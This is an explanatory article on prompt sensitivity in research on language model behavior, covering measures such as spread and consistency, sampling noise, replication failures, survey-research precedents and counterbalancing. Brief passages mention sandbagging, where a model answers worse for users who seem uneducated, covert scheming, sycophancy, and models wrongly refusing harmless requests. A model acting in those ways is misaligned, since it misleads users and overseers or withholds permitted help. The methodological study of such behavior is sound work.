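# Prompt Sensitivity and the Reality of Language Model Behavioral Effects

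## Behavioral effects, prompt changes and how sensitivity is measured

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to written input, called a prompt. Prompt sensitivity is their tendency to give different answers when the wording or layout of the prompt changes. It is a particular problem for research on how models behave. Researchers have reported that models have political leanings, personality traits, preferences and biases, and that some deceive under certain conditions. These reported regularities are called behavioral effects. If the answers behind an effect change when someone retypes the question with different spacing, the effect may be an artifact, meaning that it results from how the test was built rather than from a lasting property of the model.

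Researchers measure most behavioral effects by placing each item from a set into the same prompt template and turning the model's answers into a score. An item is one question, scenario or task. The template is the fixed text that surrounds the item and tells the model how to answer.

Work on the cultural values of language models follows this pattern. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. The questions covered topics such as trust in other people, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. They told each model to answer as a human being and to give only a number or a category. They then used a statistical method to reduce each model's ten answers to two coordinates on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places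 countries by how far their people favor self-expression over survival and secular over traditional values. Two models refused some of the questions and were not placed on the map. The other ten all landed in its self-expressive half. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues (2024), who found GPT models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad then changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative and kept the questions the same. Mistral-7B's position on the map moved by up to 2.41 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B's moved by at most 0.11. The broad finding held for every model that had a position under the neutral prompt, but whether Mistral-7B "answers like" a particular country would depend on the tone of the instructions.

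### Three kinds of prompt change

A prompt variant is one of several ways of presenting the same item. Variants differ in what they change about the presentation.

| Change | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Question: Should the city charge drivers to enter the center? A. Yes B. No C. Unsure |
| Surface | QUESTION - Should the city make drivers pay to enter the center? A. Yes B. No C. Unsure |
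| Answer-presentation | Question: Should the city charge drivers to enter the center? 1. Unsure 2. No 3. Yes |
| Framing | You own a shop in the center. Question: Should the city charge drivers to enter the center? A. Yes B. No C. Unsure |

A surface change alters a prompt's spacing, punctuation, casing, field labels (such as "Question:") or wording, and is meant to leave the meaning intact. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), replacing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

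An answer-presentation change alters the order, labels or number of the answer options. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) reversed, rotated and swapped the options, and replaced the letters A to D with numbers, Roman numerals or rare symbols.

A framing change gives the model a role, a persona or a context. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that wrongly refuse harmless requests, varies the phrasing of the task and the permitted form of the answer, and separately adds or omits a persona description. Papers use the term "framing" differently. For example, Kamal and colleagues apply "semantic framing" to paraphrases and spelling mistakes, which are surface changes.

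There is no reason to expect a model's answers to stay the same when the framing changes. A shopkeeper and a commuter may well disagree about the charge, so a model that answers differently when told to be the shopkeeper is following its instructions. It is more reasonable to expect the same answers after surface changes and answer-presentation changes, because the substance of the question stays the same.

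It is not always clear whether two prompts mean the same thing. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their 30 prompts as semantically equivalent, but each assigns the model an identity, ranging from "average" or "typical" human being to world citizen. A person asked to speak as a world citizen might reasonably report less national pride. Some of the variation Nguyen and Ahmad measured may therefore be a sensible response to a different request.

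Surface changes raise a similar doubt when they alter the wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires a reworded sentence to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. But "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" meet that standard and still suggest different things. Paraphrase is also a confounded test of sensitivity, according to the notes in *perturber* (2026), a tool for generating prompt variants, because a rewrite can make a question clearer and so raise accuracy. Changes to formatting alone are easier to defend as equivalent. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a formal grammar of prompt layouts that varies separators, spacing, casing and the style of list numbering. They left out synonym changes so that they could treat the resulting formats as equivalent.

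Even then, a change of answer may not be a mistake. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that a prompt specifies a task and also influences which task the model infers. Lettered options might suggest a school exam, for instance, and a casual lowercase question might suggest a chat, in which case the formatting carries information.

There is a stronger case that reordering or relabeling answer options shouldn't affect a model's answer than that changing the number of options shouldn't. Reordering and relabeling keep every option available. Deleting "Unsure" from the question about the city charge produces a forced choice, a question with no neutral answer, so a model that had been choosing "Unsure" must give another reply.

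How much a changed answer matters also depends on the question. Kamal and colleagues point out that a factual question has a correct answer, so a model that switches between options when the meaning stays the same has failed. On an opinion question, which has no correct answer, the model may be treating the wording or the order of the options as a cue about how to respond.

### Spread and consistency

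Two measures of sensitivity recur in this literature. Sclar and colleagues defined spread as the highest score on a whole test minus the lowest, across a set of prompt variants. Consistency, which Kamal and colleagues use as their main measure, is calculated for each item as the share of prompt variants on which a model gives its most common answer.

Suppose a test has four statements about taxation, and a model can agree (A), disagree (B) or say it is unsure (C). The score is the percentage of statements with which it agrees. A researcher runs the test with six prompt variants and gets these invented results:

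| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | A | A | A | B | B | C | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Item 2 | A | A | A | A | A | A | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Item 3 | B | B | B | B | B | A | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Item 4 | C | C | C | C | C | C | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | |

The highest score is 50% and the lowest is 25%, so the spread is 25 points. The average consistency is 0.83. The letters here stand for the content of the answers, not the labels printed in the prompt. When a variant replaces A with 1, Kamal and colleagues translate the reply back before counting, so a "1" and an "A" for the same option count as the same answer.

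The spread can be zero even when answers to individual items change with the prompt, because the changes can cancel out in the total score. If the model had answered item 3 with B, B, B, A, A, A, every variant would score 50%, although the answers to two of the four items would then depend on the prompt.

A consistency of 0.50 is low, since a model choosing at random among three options would average about 0.54 over six variants. Item 1 in the table is therefore no more stable than random choice. Spread depends only on the best and worst variants, so trying more variants can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues found a spread of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, a figure that later papers often repeat. But the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and settings in their main comparison, which covered 53 tasks with ten formats each.

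Those models were from 2023, and large spreads are not universal. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, varied by 1.4 points across four prompt variants, from 83.9% to 85.3%. The comparison cannot show that newer models are steadier, because it sets four variants against ten and the tasks differ, but it does show that sensitivity should be measured case by case.

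Other definitions are in use. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a paired measure of "sensitivity" and "consistency" by Errica and colleagues and a separate PromptSensiScore. Another index tracks how the probability of a reply changes between prompt variants. Figures from different papers are often not comparable.

### Three sources of variation

A test score can change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they usually draw each token at random from candidates weighted by probability. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers when it is sent twice, which is called variation from repeated sampling. Scores also vary with the choice of prompt variant and the choice of items. For example, a different set of statements about taxation would give a different score even with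 an identical template.

A researcher who sends each variant once and sees the answer change from A to B cannot tell whether the new wording or random sampling caused the change. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, runs each variant of each item once, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's contribution as an upper bound. Nguyen and Ahmad estimated sampling noise separately, with ten runs of one fixed prompt, but they sent each of the 30 variants to GPT-4o only once, with random sampling on, so their estimate of the prompt's effect on GPT-4o also includes some sampling noise.

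How much each source contributes to the variation depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of the output, and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Most of the remainder came from differences between models.

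More data reduces only some of this uncertainty. Adding items makes a score depend less on the particular items, and adding runs averages out the random draws. Neither reduces the uncertainty from the choice of template, which Messing stresses is the same with ten thousand items as with one hundred if the test uses a single template. If the calculation leaves out the prompt, the larger test will still have a narrower reported margin of error.

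Many researchers reduce variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. This removes most of the variation, but not all. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The outputs differed because the server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. After He replaced the relevant code with versions whose results don't depend on batch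 size, all 1,000 texts matched.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove variation caused by the choice of prompt variant, and can even magnify it. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 51% and answer B 49% under one variant, and the reverse under another. With ordinary sampling, it would answer A about half the time under both variants, and a researcher with enough runs would see almost no effect of wording. At temperature zero, it would answer A every time under the first variant and B every time under the second, and the outputs would not show that the two probabilities were nearly equal.

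Developers can no longer set the temperature for some recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter when the model's reasoning mode is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. Anyone who tests these models has to send each prompt many times and average the results, which makes a study with many prompt variants more expensive than it was in 2023.

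Some of the reported sensitivity may also arise after the model has answered, when its answer is scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, from families including GPT and Gemini, with 12 prompt templates. It found that much of the variation between templates came from rigid scoring methods that missed correct answers in unexpected words. Large sensitivity to the prompt could therefore mean either that few of the reported behavioral effects are real or that researchers have measured real effects badly.

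## The view that most reported effects are artifacts of the prompt

The most skeptical interpretation of prompt sensitivity is that most of the behavioral effects researchers have reported are not real. The argument has four steps:

1. Changes to a prompt that should not matter move results by as much as the reported effects.
2. An effect that comes and goes with such changes is not a property of the model.
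3. Researchers tested most reported effects on only one prompt or a few.
4. Therefore, most reported effects are probably not real.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) comes close to this view, but claims only that many findings may be artifacts, not that most are. Lin calls such results "measurement phantoms", meaning statistical patterns that researchers mistake for psychological traits. For example, some models agree with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". In another example, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it. This second example is weaker evidence, because an object on a box is in plain view, so the change alters the facts of the story.

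*R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents software for giving psychological tests to models, also describes much of the early work as impossible to reproduce outside each study's exact settings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell make a similar argument about measures of cultural values. Other critics compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, with earlier claims that apes had learned language.

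### How far trivial changes move results

Research on moral dilemmas offers the clearest case of a trivial prompt change shifting a result by as much as the effect itself. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto presented GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-7B with scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone must die. The models chose between two outcomes, labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto reported that most of the models, like most people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

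In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

Two faults together caused this. The model favored particular labels whatever the scenario said. When the options were labeled with letters, it almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer. Takemoto's program had also distributed the scenarios unevenly. When humans were set against pets, Case 1 spared the pets about three times as often as the humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to prefer pets, and one that always chose the second option would appear to prefer humans.

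After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg tested four open models with 16 prompt variants each. The share of scenarios on which a model gave the same answer every time was 0% for Llama-2-7B, 0.01% for Mistral-7B, 1.28% for Llama-3-8B and 12.61% for Llama-3.1-70B. This standard is demanding because one different answer out of 16 counts as a failure, and some of the differences would have come from random sampling at the temperature they used (0.6). When they kept the "Case" labels and made one other change, Llama-3.1-70B changed 16% of its answers on average.

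*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also reports on scenarios chosen to isolate one attribute at a time. Oh and Demberg compared the answers to three prompts and counted a scenario as inconsistent if any answer differed, so a model choosing at random would be inconsistent 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B was inconsistent on 16% of the scenarios about humans and pets, 22% of those about the number of lives, 45% for social status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender. Its preferences for humans and for saving more lives largely held across prompts, but its choices about gender were close to random.

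Most of the disagreement about humans and pets came from two variants. One put Case 2 before Case 1, an order that may be rare in the training data. The other asked which outcome was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which arguably changes the question. Disagreement was between 4% and 7% for each of the other five variants.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models are untenable. That conclusion is too broad, since the two main preferences persisted in the largest model they tested on the variants, and they did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on them. Lin (2025) opens *From Prompts to Constructs* with the case and presents it as a discovery about GPT models, but the reversal occurred in Llama-2-7B.

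*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the experiment to 52 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Many strongly preferred both humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Because the study kept the original prompts, it does not show that these preferences survive rewording. But a bias toward one label could not have produced both, because in the original unbalanced scenarios, always choosing Case 1 would favor more lives but also pets over humans, and always choosing Case 2 would favor humans over pets but also fewer lives.

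Trivial changes also have less effect on some newer models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B and asked who was at fault. Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is roughly what chance alone would produce, since the models' verdicts changed on 4% to 13% of disputes when they received the same text again.

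Larger changes had larger effects. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. It is debatable whether asking for the explanation first should affect the verdict, because the model can then use its explanation to reach one. The sample for this test also gave extra weight to disputes in which no one was at fault, whose verdicts were the least stable.

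Some effects are much larger than the variation that rewording causes. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) studied instructions that lead coding models to reason more, such as telling them to think deeply or to be certain. In a preregistered test of three such instructions, each worded four ways, every wording increased the amount of reasoning on each of the three models tested. Control prompts of the same length left the amount almost unchanged, at 0.96 to 1.05 times the baseline.

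*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity of language models' answers. Across 42 models, the average was 0.821 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.781 when it was paraphrased. The claim that trivial prompt changes move results as much as the effects themselves therefore holds only for some effects and models.

### Effects that vanish, reverse or change in size

When the prompt changes, an effect can vanish, reverse, or become larger or smaller, and all three happened in a single study. These changes have different implications, but the second step of the argument is that any of them means the effect is unreal.

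Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times. On six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, even on matters that divide people. Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the options for nine of these near-unanimous answers. Five of the nine were:

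| Question | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| What is your political orientation? | 99.6% strongly conservative | 99.3% strongly liberal |
| How much praise does a chairman deserve for a helpful side effect? | 99.2% "a lot" | 96.3% none |
| A 1% chance of a film star's kiss, or of $50? | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| Would you let a supermarket use footage of you in a commercial? | 99.7% yes | 92% yes |
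| May you push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 100% no | over 99% no |

The researchers counted an answer as surviving if at least 90% of runs still gave it, and six of the nine answers met that standard. The trolley answer also held when they told the model to respond as people of randomly chosen ages, races and religions.

The preference for the kiss vanished, since 54% is close to an even split. The willingness to appear in the commercial weakened slightly, which doesn't show that it was an artifact. The political answer reversed, so the result "GPT-3.5 is strongly conservative" was an artifact. The reversal also showed that the model almost always chose whichever option came last on this question, which is a behavioral effect too, though not the one the question was meant to measure.

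The model also showed some sign of a political leaning that persisted despite the reversal. Park and colleagues compared its ratings of moral concerns, such as harm and authority, with those of human participants. Even in runs where the model had called itself liberal, its ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals. The evidence is limited because the researchers describe reversing only the options for political orientation, and an order effect could also have influenced the moral ratings.

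These researchers retested their own results, whereas Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, retested a claim published by others. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five, based on one prompt for each of two dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one; in the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. Himmelreich tried four prompts per dilemma on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3, with 100 runs of each.

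On the trolley dilemma, the reported difference disappeared. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o endorsed pulling it in 14% of runs and mostly refused or gave no clear answer in the rest. It endorsed pulling the lever in 100% of runs when the prompt described the scenario in full, and in 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

The original prompt for the footbridge dilemma partly hid a difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o. With that prompt, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 2% of runs and GPT-4o in none. With the full description, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of runs and GPT-4o still in none. A poor prompt can therefore hide an effect as well as create one, but the skeptical argument is based only on prompts that create effects.

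Some of the variation did not come from the prompt. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of runs on March 5, 2026, and in 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

### How many prompts researchers use

The third step is plausible, but there seems to be no count of how many studies of model behavior rely on a single prompt. The nearest figures come from software engineering, where researchers mostly use models as tools. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 44% of papers reported results for prompt variations and 23% named prompting as a possible threat to their conclusions.

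Recent studies of moral judgment still test a limited range of prompts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used one template to ask models which of two acts was worse, and treated a full exploration of prompt design as out of scope. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a fixed set of framings and acknowledged that more prompt variations would make its results more robust.

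However, *Do large language models rank moral values?* presented each pair of acts in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. This guards against the imbalance that Oh and Demberg found in Takemoto's scenarios. Failure rates among papers from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate the problem in later papers.

An effect that researchers have tested on only one prompt may still be real, but nobody knows whether it would appear with other prompts. The skeptic can't conclude that most such effects would disappear without also knowing how often effects do disappear when researchers test them on a range of prompts.

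### The missing failure rate

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) seems to come closest to providing a failure rate. The researchers tried to replicate five published effects of prompts on how well models reason. Four were techniques for raising accuracy: telling the model to think step by step, giving it the role of an expert, adding an emotional appeal and repeating the question. The fifth was sandbagging, in which a model gives worse answers to a user who seems uneducated. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models on 750 questions they had checked by hand.

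Most of the effects did not appear. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference on average, although the original study reported an improvement of about 36%. Expert roles and emotional appeals each added about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Models did no worse for users described as uneducated than for educated ones. Only repeating the question helped significantly, and only on the two Llama 3 models.

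These results are weak evidence about prompt sensitivity, because Vaugrante and colleagues mainly changed the models and the questions, not the wording. The researchers suggest that newer models already reason step by step without being told to, in which case the original effect was real but no longer appears. Their sandbagging test used reasoning problems, whereas the original used questions about common misconceptions. Some of the tests were also too small to rule out modest effects. Repeating the question raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, but the original study had reported average gains of only 2.5 to 2.9 points.

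The emotional appeals are a better example for the skeptic. The original study's headline figure, a relative improvement of 115%, came from selecting the best of 11 appeals. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the study's data that the average improvement across all the appeals and benchmarks was 2.58%.

Even a long list of such failures would not show that most reported effects are artifacts, because researchers choose which effects to retest. Suppose the literature reports 500 effects, of which 100 are artifacts. Critics retest 40 that look doubtful, and 30 fail. Then 75% of the retested effects have failed, but only 20% of all reported effects are artifacts. A failed replication may also be easier to publish than a successful one.

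Selection can also support the skeptic's view. Himmelreich points out that researchers may try several prompts and report the ones that give the result they like. If this is common, published effects are more fragile than typical results.

Random selection would avoid the problem of selective retesting, but no published audit appears to have chosen reported language model effects at random and retested them under many prompts. In a related project, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a language model to reanalyze the data from 180 published studies, and reached the original conclusion in 80% of the cases where it could produce an estimate. But those studies were about people, and reanalyzing old data does not show whether a new prompt would give the same result.

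Projects that run human experiments on models measure how often a model behaves as human participants did, so they do not show how often findings about models are wrong either. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. Park and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 reproduced 37.5% of the eight original findings they could analyze.

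An audit of findings about models could estimate their failure rate to within about 10 percentage points from a random sample of only 100 effects. The auditors would have to decide beforehand which prompt variants count as equivalent and whether an effect that shrinks by half has failed.

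## The view that measurement is immature and can be repaired

An effect that shrinks by half when the prompt changes may be real but badly measured. On this more hopeful view, research on model behavior is young, its instruments are crude, and better ones will show which effects are real. Many early studies gave models questionnaires written for people, using a single layout. A better test would deliberately vary the layout so that its influence cancels out, then measure the effect that remains.

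This view claims only that researchers can find out which reported effects survive better measurement, even if most do not. Its main precedent is survey research, where people's answers also depend on how questions are asked.

### Wording and order effects in people

People's answers to survey questions can shift a great deal with the choice of words. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Tom Smith compared US surveys and found that support for more help to "the poor" was on average 39 percentage points higher than support for more "welfare". The difference persisted in 2020, when AP-NORC, a US polling center, reported that half of Americans thought the country spent too much on welfare, while six in ten thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor.

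Smith compared how answers to each wording related to other opinions. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, but people who opposed more spending on the poor did not. He inferred that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind, so the two wordings measure overlapping but different attitudes. He recommended using several measures of the same thing, and did not conclude that Americans have no views about poverty.

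The order of questions matters too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a September 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents rated Clinton first, and the rest rated Gore first.

| Rated honest and trustworthy | When asked about first | When asked about second |
|---|---|---|
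| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man was rated by the people asked about him first, and by 3 points when each was rated by the people asked about him second. The average of the two leads is 10.5 points. Gore was ahead in both cases, but the size of his lead depended on the order of the questions.

Pollsters now build such checks into their surveys. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes giving two wordings to random halves of a sample, so that any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. In 2005, 51% of one half favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% of the other half favored letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". Pew also shuffles answer options that have no natural order. Ordered scales, such as "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases",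 run forward for half the sample and backward for the rest. This is called counterbalancing. Each arrangement occurs equally often, so, as Pew points out, the order still affects individual answers but no longer favors any one option overall.

Some scholars did draw the skeptical conclusion about people. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many citizens lack meaningful beliefs even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the opposing position, that people have stable attitudes which surveys record with error. Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), an early statement of this position, concluded that vague questions caused nearly all of the inconsistency in voters' answers.

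Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice, a few questions apart. On average, 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if people had answered by coin flip. Correcting known faults in four questions from a national election survey made no significant difference to the rate. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human judgment itself.

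That result limits what repair can achieve. Better wording can stop a question from pushing everyone in the same direction, but individual answers may stay as random as before. The result also means that an unstable answer is poor evidence that no attitude lies behind it. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed at most 13% of their verdicts when given identical text again. By this measure they were steadier than people, although the questions were very different.

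### Separating a preference from a position effect

Counterbalancing is easier with a model than with a person, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in both orders without memory of the first answer affecting the second. Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. The average, 60%, estimates its preference for A, and the position effect is 20 points in either direction.

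Suppose instead that the figures are 100% and 0%. The average is 50%, so there is no overall preference, and the position effect is 50 points each way. A researcher who had used only the first order would have reported that the model always prefers A. Averaging over both orders can therefore recover an effect or show that there was none.

In the GPT-3.5 results of Park and colleagues, averaging over the two orders of the options removes one effect and leaves another. The model almost always called itself strongly conservative with one order and almost never with the other, so the average is about 50% and the conservative leaning on that question disappears. When choosing between a small chance of a kiss from a film star and a small chance of $50, it chose the kiss in 100% of runs with one order and 54% with the other. The average is 77%, a clear preference that the 54% figure alone would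 have hidden. Even 77% may be too low, because a share can't rise above 100% however strongly the position favors an option.

As this example suggests, a simple average over the two orders is accurate only if position helps an option in one order as much as it hurts it in the other. The average can also miss a weak preference. If position decides the answer every time, a model that slightly prefers A will choose it 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, and so will a model with no preference.

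Researchers disagree about whether models favor a place in the list or a letter such as "A", according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Counterbalancing can work in either case, because if the letters stay in alphabetical order and the answers move among them, each answer appears equally often in first place and next to the letter A. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did this with every possible order for questions with six or fewer answers. Seven answers have 5,040 possible orders, so the researchers used at most 5,000 for longer lists, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

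Features of a prompt can also interact. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one answer position up to 91.67% of the time. They tested all 32 combinations of five prompt features with two settings each, and the bias disappeared only when they pooled all 32. This factorial design shows which features affect the answers and also lets researchers average over them.

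Counterbalancing has since become part of ordinary studies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were all based on Phi-3-mini, and the researchers suspect that its small size explains why the effect was so strong. They used the reversed scale for half of the responses to each question and converted those responses back to the original scale before analyzing them.

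Some newer models need much less correction. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of when models give in to users, put each item to each model 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of item-model pairs, and putting an option first raised its share of answers by only 2.1 points. The main exception in later questions was gpt-5-mini, which leaned toward the last option by 23.3 points on yes/no questions but toward the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open format. Subtracting the position effect measured in one format from results in the other would have made the error worse, so each format needs its own counterbalancing.

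### Tests designed for models

Balancing the order of the options can't fix a question that suits models badly. A person rating the statement "I am outgoing and sociable" sums up years of experience, but it is unclear what a model would be summing up. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) had models make decisions instead of rating such statements. Their test, TRAIT, covers the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy).

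They started with the 71 statements of two established questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then wrote five scenarios for each using a database of everyday situations. In one of the resulting 8,000 items, a user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers, such as keeping the walks social, fit an extravert, and the other two, such as walking alone, fit an introvert. Two psychology professionals checked 200 items and matched the answers to the intended level of the trait 97.5% of the time.

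Lee and colleagues then measured how often answers changed when they altered the order of the options, the wording of the item or the instructions around it. They averaged the results over eight models: GPT-3.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They also tested Anthropic-Eval, an older set of 8,000 yes/no questions that a language model had written.

| Answers that changed | Option order | Paraphrase | Instructions |
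|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five: Big Five Inventory | 62.0% | 22.9% | 37.2% |
| Big Five: Anthropic-Eval | 36.7% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| Big Five: TRAIT | 33.5% | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| Dark Triad: Short Dark Triad | 66.5% | 27.3% | 54.7% |
| Dark Triad: Anthropic-Eval | 40.2% | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| Dark Triad: TRAIT | 28.2% | 16.8% | 28.1% |

TRAIT was far less sensitive to option order than the human questionnaires, but some of that improvement probably comes from the answer format. The human questionnaires use a scale of agreement, which gives a model more ways to change its answer than TRAIT's choice between high and low. A model answering at random would change its answer 80% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% of the time on a two-way choice.

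Anthropic-Eval is therefore the fairer comparison, because its questions also have two possible answers. On the Big Five, TRAIT was only slightly less sensitive to option order than Anthropic-Eval, and it was more sensitive to the instructions. It was no steadier under paraphrase than the Big Five Inventory. On the Dark Triad, it was steadier than both older tests on every measure, which is better evidence that the scenarios themselves help. About a third of TRAIT's Big Five answers still changed with the order of the options, so Lee and colleagues present each item in two orders and average the results.

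When the models could reply freely, they also refused fewer of TRAIT's Big Five items (3.1%) than of the Big Five Inventory's questions (53.9%). Lee and colleagues told models to be high or low in a trait and checked whether the score moved accordingly. It did in 77.5% of cases with TRAIT's Big Five items and in 45.0% with the Big Five Inventory. A test that fails this check may not measure personality, even if its scores are stable.

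### Reliability and validity together

Lin makes that distinction central to *From Prompts to Constructs*. A score is reliable if it stays about the same when a researcher repeats the test, uses an equivalent prompt or compares items meant to measure the same thing. It is valid if it means what the researcher takes it to mean. Reliability limits how well a test can predict anything else, because the correlation between a score and another measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, a study could observe a correlation of at most about 0.63, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable.

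A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong. Lin's example is a fever thermometer in boiling water, which would give the same maximum reading every time. A model could likewise get the same personality score under every prompt because it has learned which answers people approve of.

Lin's "dual-validity" framework therefore sets two requirements beyond reliability. The first, from psychological testing, is evidence that the score means what it is taken to mean. The items should cover the whole trait, answers to them should go together as theory predicts, and the score should predict other behavior. The second, from experimental research, is evidence that the result was caused by the factor the researcher changed and not by something that changed with it. How much evidence a study needs depends on its claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts may need to show only that it sorts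 them accurately and consistently, while one who reports that a model is anxious has to show that "anxious" describes something in the model.

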